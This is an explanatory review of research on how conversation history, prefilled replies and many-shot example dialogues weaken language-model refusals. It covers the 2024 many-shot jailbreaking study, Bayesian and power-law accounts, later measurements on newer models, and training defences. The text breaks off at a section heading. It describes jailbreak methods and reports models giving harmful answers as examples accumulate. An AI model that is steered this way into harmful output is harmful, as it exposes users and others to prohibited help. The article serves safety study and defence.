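# How conversation history and context length change whether language models refuse

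## What conversation history is and how its effect on refusals is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their models to answer most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help building a weapon. Whether a model refuses depends on both the request and the text before it. A model may decline a question at the start of a chat and answer the same question fifty messages later. Researchers have studied this effect using long conversations, example dialogues written in advance, irrelevant text, and replies whose opening words they set.

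The request is the final user message, the one whose answer is judged. The history is everything else the model reads before it continues the text: earlier turns, example dialogues, filler text, or the start of its own reply. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

### The context window and the chat format

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is all the text a model can draw on when it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, separate from the far larger body of text used in training. Many of Anthropic's models now have a window of one million tokens, and the rest have 200,000. User messages, replies, documents, tool output and the model's written reasoning can all take up space in it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, so a change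 in refusals over a long context may be part of a more general decline. When a conversation nears the limit, software can replace its early part with a summary, and the model then no longer reads the user's original messages from that part.

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, explains how the software builds this sequence. It starts with a list of messages, each with a role: user, assistant, or system (the developer's general instructions). A template joins the messages into one string and adds control tokens that mark who is speaking. The string usually ends with the tokens that open a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. A developer can also supply the first words of that message, called a prefilled reply, for the model to continue.

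By default, the model keeps nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the developer sends the full history with every new message, and that the earlier assistant messages do not have to come from Claude, Anthropic's model. OpenAI's *conversation state* describes each text generation request as independent. Both companies can store a conversation on their own servers, but this changes little except who assembles the sequence. The assistant label therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote a turn, since the control tokens around it are the same if a researcher wrote it.

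A model may still be able to tell from a turn's wording that it did not write it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) first collected harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as liking indie games better than blockbusters. They then inserted text on the assistant's side that argued for the opposite choice, and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from outside. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. Under the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. In 28% of the trials with an invented earlier turn, it returned to its usual preference without reporting anything odd.

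G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models predicted the next token with more confidence when the preceding text was their own than when another model had written it, a sign that they recognize their own writing. The difference was about zero in models with 2 billion parameters and largest in those with 70 billion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results on self-recognition as mixed. Current models can therefore distinguish their own earlier turns from other text to some extent, but not reliably. This complicates refusal tests, because a history written by hand may not have the same effect as one the model produced itself.

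### Why short training examples might leave a gap

Safety training comes after a model has learned to predict text. Developers collect harmful requests, pair them with the kind of reply they want, and adjust the model until it tends to reply that way. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a typical dataset for this stage. It has 10,000 records, half with safety prompts and half with ordinary ones, and the replies to the safety prompts refuse clearly and point to a legitimate alternative.

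Salmani and Lewis (2026) state in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety procedures train models on short, single-prompt examples of harmful requests. They cite two works from 2022 and 2023 for this and did no count of their own. If nearly all the examples are short, the training directly shapes behaviour only in short contexts, and what the model does after a hundred turns depends on how well that training generalises.

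Outsiders mostly cannot check the premise for the leading commercial models because, as Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) note in *Fixing It in Post*, most of the data used at this stage is proprietary. They instead examined two large open collections and found that 95% of the examples in Tulu-3-SFT-Mix have a single turn, while 70% of those in SmolTalk have several. Both figures cover all subjects, not just safety. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that only six consisted of good example interactions made for training, but they did not report how much of the data was single-turn or multi-turn.

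The evidence on length alone is firmer, if narrow. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that about 98% of its fine-tuning data is under 8,000 tokens, less than one percent of a million-token window. Even *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for multi-turn safety, trains on 400 single-turn requests and explicitly assumes that the method carries over to longer dialogues. The premise is therefore reasonable for open models, though SmolTalk is a reason not to state it too broadly. It is unconfirmed for closed models, although OpenAI has said publicly that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

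Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that the format of the training data matters. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers at the end of a conversation with the same model's answers to the equivalent request on its own. A score of 50% would mean no difference in quality. An early version of the open model Olmo 3 7B scored 30.1%, which rose to 42.9% after further training with 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The test measured general answer quality, and refusals might respond differently.

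Harmful-response rates can be either higher or lower in multi-turn tests than in single-turn tests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports tests on models from before 2025. On one set of requests, Phi (4B)'s harmful-response rate rose from 9% in single-turn tests to 35% in multi-turn tests. On another set, Qwen-2 (7B)'s rate fell from 79% to 9%.

### Comparing the same request with and without a history

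To isolate the effect of history, a researcher holds the request fixed and changes only what precedes it. Call the request x and the history h, and let R(x, h) be the refusal rate: the share of times the model declines to answer x after reading h. The quantity of interest is

R(x, h) − R(x, no history).

Model outputs are partly random, so each refusal rate must be measured with repeated samples or averaged over many requests. If a model refuses 95 times out of 100 without a history and 60 times out of 100 with one, the effect is −35 percentage points. If the model already answers a request every time without a history, the test cannot show whether a history reduces refusals.

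Rewording x, translating it or moving it to a different topic also changes refusal rates, but experiments that do this measure R(x′, no history), where x′ is the altered request. Many real conversations change both the request and the history. A last message such as "and the second one?" means nothing without the earlier turns, so it has no single-turn counterpart. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by making every user message self-contained and giving every model the same earlier assistant turns. They also limited conversations to eight user turns, about 4,700 tokens at most, to keep long-context problems out of the comparison.

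Experiments with a live or simulated user have less of this control. The user reacts to each reply, so the last message differs between conversations, and only the user's aim stays fixed. These experiments therefore measure the effect of the whole conversation, including the wording of the last message.

Studies place history on several scales:

- The number of example dialogues counts the question-and-answer pairs that stand in the context as if they had already taken place.
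- The number of tokens gives the length of the history, whatever it contains.
- The number of turns counts exchanges between the user and the model.
- The number of prefilled tokens says how much of the reply the researcher wrote before the model took over.
- The source of the earlier turns records whether the model under test wrote them, or whether they form an inherited conversation from another model or a human writer.

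These scales overlap because a conversation with more turns normally also has more tokens and more of the model's own past replies. Salmani and Lewis say that their design cannot separate these factors.

Papers also differ in how they count conversation length. Salmani and Lewis count single messages, starting from zero, so their depth of 11 is 6 turns and their depth of 101 is 51 turns. Fifty-one turns is long for this field. *SafeMT* (2025), a test for models that also take images, compares a single prompt with dialogues of 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists test sets for multi-turn attacks, including one of 537 dialogues averaging 5.4 turns and one of 4,053 averaging 4.8. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compares three image-and-text datasets, none of which has a dialogue of more than ten turns.

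### Outcome measures

The refusal rate counts only replies that decline, while the safe-response rate counts every reply judged safe, including one that gives harmless general information or directs the user to help. This difference has become more important as training methods have changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking for safe completion, where the model gives whatever help it safely can. A model trained this way can refuse less often without becoming less safe. The harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.

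Conversations with several turns allow further measures, and these can disagree about the same data. Take an invented set of ten conversations, five turns each, in which every user message is a harmful request:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 6 | safe | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 7 | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
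| 8 | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 9 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 10 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |

Eight of the 50 replies are unsafe, so the harmful-response rate per turn is 16% and the safe-response rate is 84%. If 30 of the 42 safe replies are refusals, the refusal rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The any-turn failure rate, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The collapse rate covers only the eight conversations that begin with a safe reply. Three of them later contain an unsafe one, so the rate is 37.5%. A paper could correctly report 16%, 37.5% or 50% from this table, depending on which measure it used.

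Only the rates at particular turns show whether behaviour got worse as the conversations went on. Here the safe-response rate falls from 80% at turn 1 to 70% at turn 5. The any-turn rate is a poor measure of this change because it rises with conversation length even when history has no effect. If a model had a 2% chance of an unsafe reply at every turn, regardless of earlier turns, about 10% of its five-turn conversations and about 64% of its fifty-turn conversations would contain a failure. The collapse rate has the same problem. Both rates are still useful for estimating how often a user will eventually get an unsafe answer.

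Another measure, negative log-likelihood, does not require the model to generate a reply. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, such as a harmful answer chosen by the researcher. It is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, so lower values mean the answer is more likely. It can change even while the model still refuses every time. Researchers at Anthropic used it in 2024 to fit a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line has an intercept (its starting height) and a slope (how steeply it falls as examples are added).

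### How replies are judged

A person or a program has to judge whether each reply is a refusal, safe or harmful. Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier (a model built only for this task) that labels each reply safe or unsafe. They used it in all their tests, so their figures can be compared with each other. They acknowledge that another judge might treat vague refusals or partial help differently.

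Other studies have a general-purpose language model judge replies against written criteria. Such a model can make finer distinctions than safe or unsafe, but it also makes its own errors. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide whether a reply had moved away from the inserted text, then checked its verdicts against those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), but two models can make the same mistake. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, warn that model judges add uncertainty unless researchers anchor them to human judgement or to the facts of the task. Human judges cost more and work slowly, so researchers often use them to label only a sample and report how often the automatic judge agrees with them.

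Researchers testing the effect of history must also decide how much of the conversation to show the judge. A judge that sees only the last reply may miss what a phrase like "yes, that amount" refers to, while one that sees everything may mark a harmless reply as unsafe because the messages around it are alarming. *CompanionSafe* (2026) gives an idea of how large such errors can be. It trained two versions of a classifier for companion chatbots on equal numbers of examples. The version trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 46% of safe cases, compared with 27% for the version trained on conversations cut at the first offending turn. If a judge's false alarms become more common as the history gets longer or more hostile, the measured safe-response rate will fall even if the model's behaviour has not changed.

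### Histories that change the right answer

Some histories don't change the correct response to x. Fifty pages about gardening don't affect whether a model should explain how to build a weapon, and neither does an earlier turn in which it wrongly began to explain. In these cases, any difference between R(x, h) and R(x, no history) is an error, including a rise in refusals when x is a harmless question.

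Other histories contain information that should affect the response. Suppose someone asks for the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. If they have been chatting about a sprained ankle, the model should simply answer. If they have spent several messages talking about wanting to die, a good reply addresses the danger first and may leave the number out. A model with identical refusal rates in both cases would be failing in one of them. Comparison with the no-history baseline still shows that the model responded to the context, but not whether the response was good. To assess that, researchers must separately decide the right answer for each pair of request and history, and in medicine or mental health reasonable experts may disagree.

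## Hundreds of example dialogues: the 2024 many-shot study

Adding invented example dialogues to a prompt should not change the right answer. A model that should refuse to help with fraud should refuse just as firmly after two hundred exchanges in which an assistant helps with it. At first, researchers could test this with only a handful of examples because context windows were short. During 2023, the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, and Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room to test hundreds of examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do, and a "shot" is an example.

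### What the study varied and counted

Each example paired a question with a harmful answer written by another model, so none of the assistant turns in the history came from the model under test. The researchers varied the number of examples before the request. They measured harmful-response rates on the same requests at every length, so only the history changed.

The researchers used three sets of tasks. The malicious-use set has about 10,000 questions that the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prohibit, in categories such as deception and illegal goods. The researchers read 200 questions from each category to check that a direct answer would do harm, and sampled 512 per category for the measurements. The personality set comes from a public collection of yes-or-no questions about whether the model agrees with statements typical of psychopathy, narcissism and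 similar traits. The insult set has 568 harmless questions that people had put to a chatbot, and the harmful response is an insult.

In the insult set, the model should answer politely, so a refusal would be a mistake. The study therefore measures how far examples move a model away from its trained behaviour, of which refusal is one kind.

The team ran most of its experiments on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and also used it as the judge. The researchers gave it about 12 correctly labelled replies as examples, then had it classify other replies as refusals or potentially harmful answers. It matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 70%, but a measured rate of 1% could be entirely due to the judge's errors. For the personality set, the team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. All five models date from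 2023, so their rates are now of historical interest.

### Rates on Claude 2.0 and other models

The table gives the harmful-response rates of Claude 2.0 on the malicious-use set, in percent, as Anil and colleagues report them.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
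| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

With up to eight example dialogues, Claude 2.0 almost never gave a harmful answer. With 205, it gave harmful answers to more than half the requests in three of the four categories. The rates were still rising at the longest histories, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

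In outline, the paper reports that the method fails on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, but results vary considerably by task. On the insult set, the success rate passed 50% after about 8 examples and 90% after 256. On the personality set, about 128 examples brought all five models close to 100%. On violent or hateful requests, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer about 60% of the time after 205 examples. Part of the reason may be that a yes-or-no answer to a personality question departs much less from normal behaviour than a page of instructions does.

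A separate part of the same team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 answered 31% of 200 requests harmfully. The best of the other automated methods that HarmBench's creators had tried on this model reached 2%. The replication was not independent, but it shows that the result held with different requests, code and judge. The paper gives no error bars, and its authors say they preferred to show the same trend on many datasets rather than one precise figure.

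### Why the researchers also measured probabilities

The measured rate of harmful answers reveals little when such answers are rare. If one model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and another once in a million, a test with 512 requests will almost certainly find a rate of zero for both, although the first is ten times as likely to fail. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers.

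They summed the negative log-likelihood over all the tokens of an answer, so its size depends heavily on the answer's length. For the malicious-use set, the values range from about 400 to 560. At 400, the model has practically no chance of producing that exact paragraph, but it may still answer harmfully most of the time because it could write countless other harmful paragraphs. The negative log-likelihood converts directly into a rate only when the answer is a single word, as in the personality set.

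As the number of examples grew, the averages followed a simple formula:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

n is the number of examples, and P is the probability that the model assigns to the chosen harmful answer after reading them. The logarithm is natural, and E is the average over many requests. K is the level that the curve approaches as n grows. C is the height of the curve above K after one example, and α sets how fast that height shrinks as examples are added. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α.

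### Why a smooth law looks like a sudden rise

This example assumes a one-token answer with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that all requests behave alike. Each fourfold increase in examples then halves the negative log-likelihood. The last column shows the expected number of harmful answers from 50 requests.

| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer | Expected in 50 requests |
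|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 7 |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 18 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 30 |

The same formula applies throughout, although the last column alone would make it look as if something had switched on after the fourth example. Going from 1 to 4 examples halves the negative log-likelihood, as does going from 16 to 64, but the earlier step adds less than 2 percentage points to the probability and the later one adds 23. Plotted against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the negative log-likelihood equals 1, in this case at 64 examples.

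Safety tests that use only a few examples can mislead. A developer who tries four examples, sees one harmful answer in fifty and concludes that examples have little effect would be badly wrong about what happens with 256 examples. If the developer had measured the negative log-likelihoods at 1, 4 and 16 examples, they could have fitted the trend and extrapolated it to 256.

If K were 1 instead of 0, every value in the second column would rise by 1 and every probability would fall to 37% of its former value. The probability would be 22% at 256 examples and could not exceed 37% with any number of examples. On logarithmic axes, the line would bend and level off. A training method that raised K would therefore protect a model at any context length, but Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in K during the training they tried. For long answers, K is probably above zero even without such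 training, because no conversation history lets a model predict the exact wording of a paragraph.

The formula fails at n = 0, where it gives an infinite negative log-likelihood and so a probability of zero. The paper's appendix gives a version that stays finite, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c sets how many examples it takes before the curve starts to fall steeply. This version fits better at small n, though the researchers acknowledge that this may only be because it has an extra adjustable parameter.

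### What moved the intercept and what moved the slope

Halving α has a much larger effect than doubling C in the worked example, where the model reaches a probability of 37% at 64 examples. Doubling C to 16 raises the number of examples needed to 256, which easily fit in a long context window. Halving α to 0.25 raises it to 4,096.

Anil and colleagues changed the format of the histories in the insult set by altering the speaker labels. This shifted the intercept substantially but barely changed the slope. Insults became somewhat more likely, possibly because the altered histories looked less like the conversations used in safety training. The team also found that, over the first few exchanges, a model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the usual user and assistant labels. This would explain why the format matters at the start but not later.

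Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper curves and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. The authors took this as a warning that the problem might grow with scale. But in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changes only the final level K, not the slope, fitted the results well on ordinary tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

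The team also tested whether examples have to match the topic of the request. When the requests were about deception and the examples were only about discrimination, the effect disappeared. When the examples came from every category except deception, the harmful-response rate was about the same as with matching examples. For most other categories, mixed examples from outside the topic were less effective than matching ones, but the rates still rose steadily as the number of examples increased. These comparisons used only rates, so they cannot show whether a mismatch changes the intercept, the slope or both.

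Context length alone cannot fully explain why refusals weakened in Claude 2.0, because histories made only of discrimination examples had no effect on requests about deception, however many examples they held. More examples always meant more tokens, though, so length might still have contributed whatever the context contained, and one later study found that length mattered more than the examples did.

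Ordinary safety training and training on many-shot histories both raised the intercept but left the slope roughly unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reach a different conclusion about how training can affect the slope, but they confirm the basic pattern. On the open model Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers became steadily more likely as the number of examples rose to 48, and the trend again followed a power law. They averaged the negative log-likelihood per token instead of summing it, so their intercepts cannot be compared with those of the 2024 study.

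### In-context learning as an explanation

Language models can learn a task from examples in the context without further training, an ability researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a list of English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word. Anil and colleagues proposed that many-shot histories work through the same mechanism, with the model learning the task from the harmful examples.

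They tested the idea on six sets of harmless questions, covering logic, trivia and common sense, using the model that became Claude 2.0 before its safety training. The negative log-likelihood of the right answers again fell along power laws. They call this only "some evidence" of a shared mechanism, and that caution seems right, because unrelated processes can easily produce curves of the same shape.

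The appendix contains a simplified mathematical model of how such a law could arise. It assumes that one component of the network averages summaries of the examples, and that everything after it depends on the examples only through that average. The average is noisy with few examples. As n grows, it settles towards a fixed value and the remaining error in the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with α = 1. The simplified model shows that a power law is a natural outcome, but it doesn't explain the measured slopes, which vary with the size of the language model.

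If in-context learning explains the effect, models that learn better from examples should be more affected, and weakening in-context learning in general to suppress the effect should also make a model worse at legitimate tasks, such as following a customer's examples of how to label documents. The steeper slopes of the larger Claude models fit the first prediction. The second is why later studies of defences report performance on harmless tasks next to their safety results.

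### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Another explanation is that models are first trained on text from many kinds of writers, and predicting the next word well requires estimating which kind is writing. Safety training makes a careful assistant by far the most likely speaker in a chat. Each harmful example is evidence for a different speaker, and after enough of them the model continues as that speaker. Researchers call this explanation Bayesian, after the rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

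For illustration, suppose the odds that the speaker is harmful start at one to a million, and each example is twice as likely to come from the harmful speaker as from the careful one. Each example then doubles the odds. The probability of the harmful speaker is about 3% after 15 examples, about 50% after 20, and 97% after 25. A starting belief (the prior) and steady evidence are therefore enough to produce a sudden rise, without a built-in threshold.

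Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had turned this picture into a theorem before the many-shot experiments. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with starting weight w. (The paper calls the weight α, but it has nothing to do with the slope of a power law.) If w is above zero and the two components differ enough, there is a text that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved component. The length of this text, in sentences, is

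(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where β is a lower bound on how well one sentence of ill-behaved text tells the two components apart, on average, and ε is how close to the ill-behaved component the model should come.

Most importantly, w appears inside a logarithm. Safety training that made the ill-behaved component a thousand times less likely would add log 1,000, about 6.9, to the sum in brackets. With β = 5, at the low end of the estimates for Llama models, the required text would grow by less than two sentences. In this framework, safety training can delay the failure, but the failure remains possible unless training removes the component entirely or the context window is too short to hold the required text.

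The theorem depends on the mixture assumption. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a substitute for the ill-behaved component. The chat version of Llama 2 13B changed its behaviour after about three sentences. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of examples, but the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

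Another theorem in the same paper covers live conversations, where the model writes its own replies and each safe reply is evidence for the well-behaved component. To guarantee the same result, the user must therefore supply additional text in proportion to what the model has written. If this is right, it should be harder to make a model misbehave in a live conversation than with a prewritten history of the same length, which lacks the model's own refusals.

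### Where the two accounts differ

In the 2024 measurements, the curves of negative log-likelihood become nearly straight on logarithmic axes once there are enough examples. The simplest Bayesian model, which gives every example equal weight, instead implies a curve that bends downwards on those axes, falling gently at first and then steeply. Later examples must therefore add less evidence than earlier ones, perhaps because they repeat much of what the model has already read.

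Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) built this into the theory in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their version, the total evidence from N examples grows as N^(1−α), so with α = 0.5, four times as many examples supply only twice as much evidence. They repeated the personality tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two other open models of similar size, with up to 128 examples, and found the S-shaped curves the theory predicts.

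Their more telling test changed the model's starting belief, or prior, directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. If the Bayesian account is right, steering changes the prior, the examples supply the evidence, and the two effects add up on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Steering should then shift the S-curve to the left or right, so that the same behaviour appears after fewer or more examples, and it did. The researchers left out some steering strengths when fitting the formula, and its predictions for those strengths correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The in-context learning account makes no prediction about steering, so this result favours the Bayesian one, at least for yes-or-no questions on models of about 8 billion parameters.

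Comparing curves without such an intervention is much less conclusive. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted four formulas, including a Bayesian one and the power law, to seven open models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. All four had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better at forecasting in a test on small models that the team had trained on artificial data. When the researchers fitted each formula to only the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula's error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law. They conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

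They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. In the Bayesian fit, this training lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the belief in that behaviour still rose to its maximum. A lower prior with unchanged evidence is close to what Anil and colleagues had described as a higher intercept with the same slope. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to recognise from a few sentences, so that each sentence has more effect. In their experiments, β was about five times larger after safety training than before.

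The two accounts can both be true, since in-context learning may itself work by something like Bayesian updating, but they suggest different experiments. On the in-context learning account, the main variables are the number of examples and how well the model learns from them. On the Bayesian account, safe examples in the same history should also matter, because they count as evidence in the other direction. Anil and colleagues tried adding safe examples as a defence, and 20 refusals placed ahead of 205 harmful examples lowered the harmful-response rate on deception requests from 61% to 54%.

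### The share of harmful examples, and newer models

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, varied both the number and the share of harmful examples. They tested seven models that take images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In their theory each harmful example adds an amount a to the log-odds of harmful behaviour and each safe example subtracts an amount b. With k examples, of which a share r is harmful, the total change is

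k·(r·a − (1 − r)·b)

For a given number of examples, a larger harmful share should always raise the harmful-response rate. With the share held fixed, adding examples makes harmful answers more likely if the share is above b/(a + b) and less likely if it is below.

These are the harmful-response rates, in percent, from the text-only part of the study. Each is the average of five runs, which typically varied by two or three points.

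| History | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| 4 harmful | 29.2 | 37.6 |
| 8 harmful | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| 12 harmful | 46.9 | 50.5 |
| 2 harmful, 6 safe | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| 4 harmful, 4 safe | 28.6 | 30.1 |
| 6 harmful, 2 safe | 34.8 | 36.1 |

The rate rises with the number of harmful examples in both models. It also rises with the harmful share when the total number of dialogues stays at eight. This second comparison tests the effect of harmful content separately from the number of dialogues, which the 2024 study could not do directly. A longer history cannot explain the difference unless the harmful dialogues were longer than the safe ones.

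With two harmful examples among eight, both models were roughly back at their rates without any history. Under the formula, this puts the break-even share near one quarter, meaning one harmful example weighs about as much as three safe ones. The four-and-four history fits that ratio less well. If safe examples weighed a third as much as harmful ones, adding four safe examples to four harmful ones should have lowered GPT-5.4's rate by several points, but it fell by 0.6. Given the variation between runs, the ratio is only a rough guide.

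Giving every harmful example equal weight fits the data poorly here too. For GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log-odds by about 1.2, and the next eight added only about 0.8. Bigelow and colleagues built the same slowing into their formula.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their measurements and used it to predict the rest, with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. This shows that the rates vary smoothly and predictably. It is weaker support for the theory, because the curve adds separate terms for number and share, whereas the theory multiplies them.

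Two of the 2024 findings reappear in the newer models. GPT-5.4's rate was 26% with eight harmful examples from a single category and 42% with examples from eight categories. Variety still matters, although here even narrow examples had a clear effect. Among the open Qwen3-VL models, the 30-billion-parameter model started at a lower rate than the 2-billion-parameter model (21% versus 37%), but its rate rose more over 12 examples (39 points versus 35). Spreading the examples over separate turns made only a modest difference. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, eight text examples gave a rate of 47% when spread over turns and 53% when presented together.

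These percentages are not directly comparable with those for Claude 2.0. Zhang and colleagues had altered the wording or images of their requests to make refusal less likely, so even the rates without any examples are for requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Their test questions also include personal legal, financial and medical advice, much of which is far milder than the material in the malicious-use set. Four examples raised GPT-5.4's rate by 18 points, while eight hardly changed Claude 2.0's rate on the malicious-use set, but these differences in the tests mean the results don't show that models have become easier to sway. Zhang and colleagues' results do show that harmful examples still raise harmful-response rates in 2026 models when the request stays the same. They cover at most 12 examples, too few to show whether the rise continues into the hundreds as it did in 2024.

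## Training models to resist harmful example dialogues

Someone can always write a longer history of harmful example dialogues than any in the training data, so training a model to refuse has to carry over to example counts it has never seen. One way to test this is to train on histories with up to 10 examples and test on histories with up to 30. If the model has only become harder to sway, harmful answers will still grow more likely as examples are added, but from a lower starting point. Adding examples should not have this effect if the model has learned to disregard them.

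In the power law, a higher intercept corresponds to the first result and a flatter slope to the second. Raising the intercept makes a harmful answer less likely at every length, but a long enough history still makes one likely. If the slope were zero, 200 examples would have no more effect than one.

### How much a delay is worth

The worked example used a one-token answer, C = 8 and α = 0.5, and the harmful answer reached a probability of 37% after 64 examples. Reaching that probability takes C^(1/α) examples, so doubling C multiplies the number needed by 2^(1/α). The last column below assumes 340 tokens per example, roughly the average in the longest histories that Anil and colleagues used.

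| α | C | Examples needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 64 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 256 | 87,000 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4,096 | 1.4 million |
| 0.25 | 16 | 65,536 | 22 million |

Doubling C multiplies the required history by 4 when α is 0.5 and by 16 when α is 0.25, so the same increase in the intercept lengthens the required history more when the curve is flatter.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on the size of the context window. At 340 tokens each, about 590 examples fit into 200,000 tokens and about 2,900 into a million. With α = 0.5, C would have to be about 54 to keep the probability under 37% throughout a million-token window, and about 250 to keep it under 1%. A developer could in principle reach such values, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for products with a limited window.

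The margin can shrink again, though. Combining the examples with another known jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every length tested, which amounts to lowering the intercept. Longer context windows also reduce the margin. The longest windows grew 2,500-fold during 2023, and with α = 0.5 a developer would have had to multiply C by 50 to offset that growth.

### Ordinary and targeted training on Claude models

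Anil and colleagues first examined how the curves changed during the ordinary training of a Claude model. In the supervised stage, the model imitates good replies. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes its own replies and a second model scores them. During both stages, harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples still raised their probability about as quickly as before. The researchers describe the intercept as rising in the main text but as decreasing in one figure caption. The main text is correct, because the figure plots the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which rises as those answers become less likely.

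Reinforcement learning also changes how sharply a model concentrates probability on its most likely answers, which alone could make a harmful answer look rarer. To test this, the team rescaled the model's probabilities over a range of settings. Even the best setting lowered the intercept only slightly compared with its rise during training, so most of that rise needs another explanation.

The researchers then used supervised training on histories with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final request could each be harmless or harmful, and the researchers trained the model to give a harmless final reply in all eight combinations. During training, which ran to about a billion tokens, they tested the model on histories of up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, and the slope for harmful answers hardly changed.

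The training did reduce the slope for harmless examples to zero. These examples had previously made harmless answers more likely, but afterwards they made no difference, presumably because the model already gave such answers without them. The training had thus taught the model to answer harmlessly by default, but not to disregard harmful examples.

Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave a similar result. The team replaced the usual safety prompts with harmful histories of up to 10 examples, and the model lost reward whenever it continued the pattern. The intercept rose but the slope did not change, even when these histories made up half of the training prompts. Anil and colleagues do not rule out that a different kind of training could work, but they say it would have to reduce the slope or raise K, the level at which the curve flattens.

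### A flatter slope on Llama 3.1 8B

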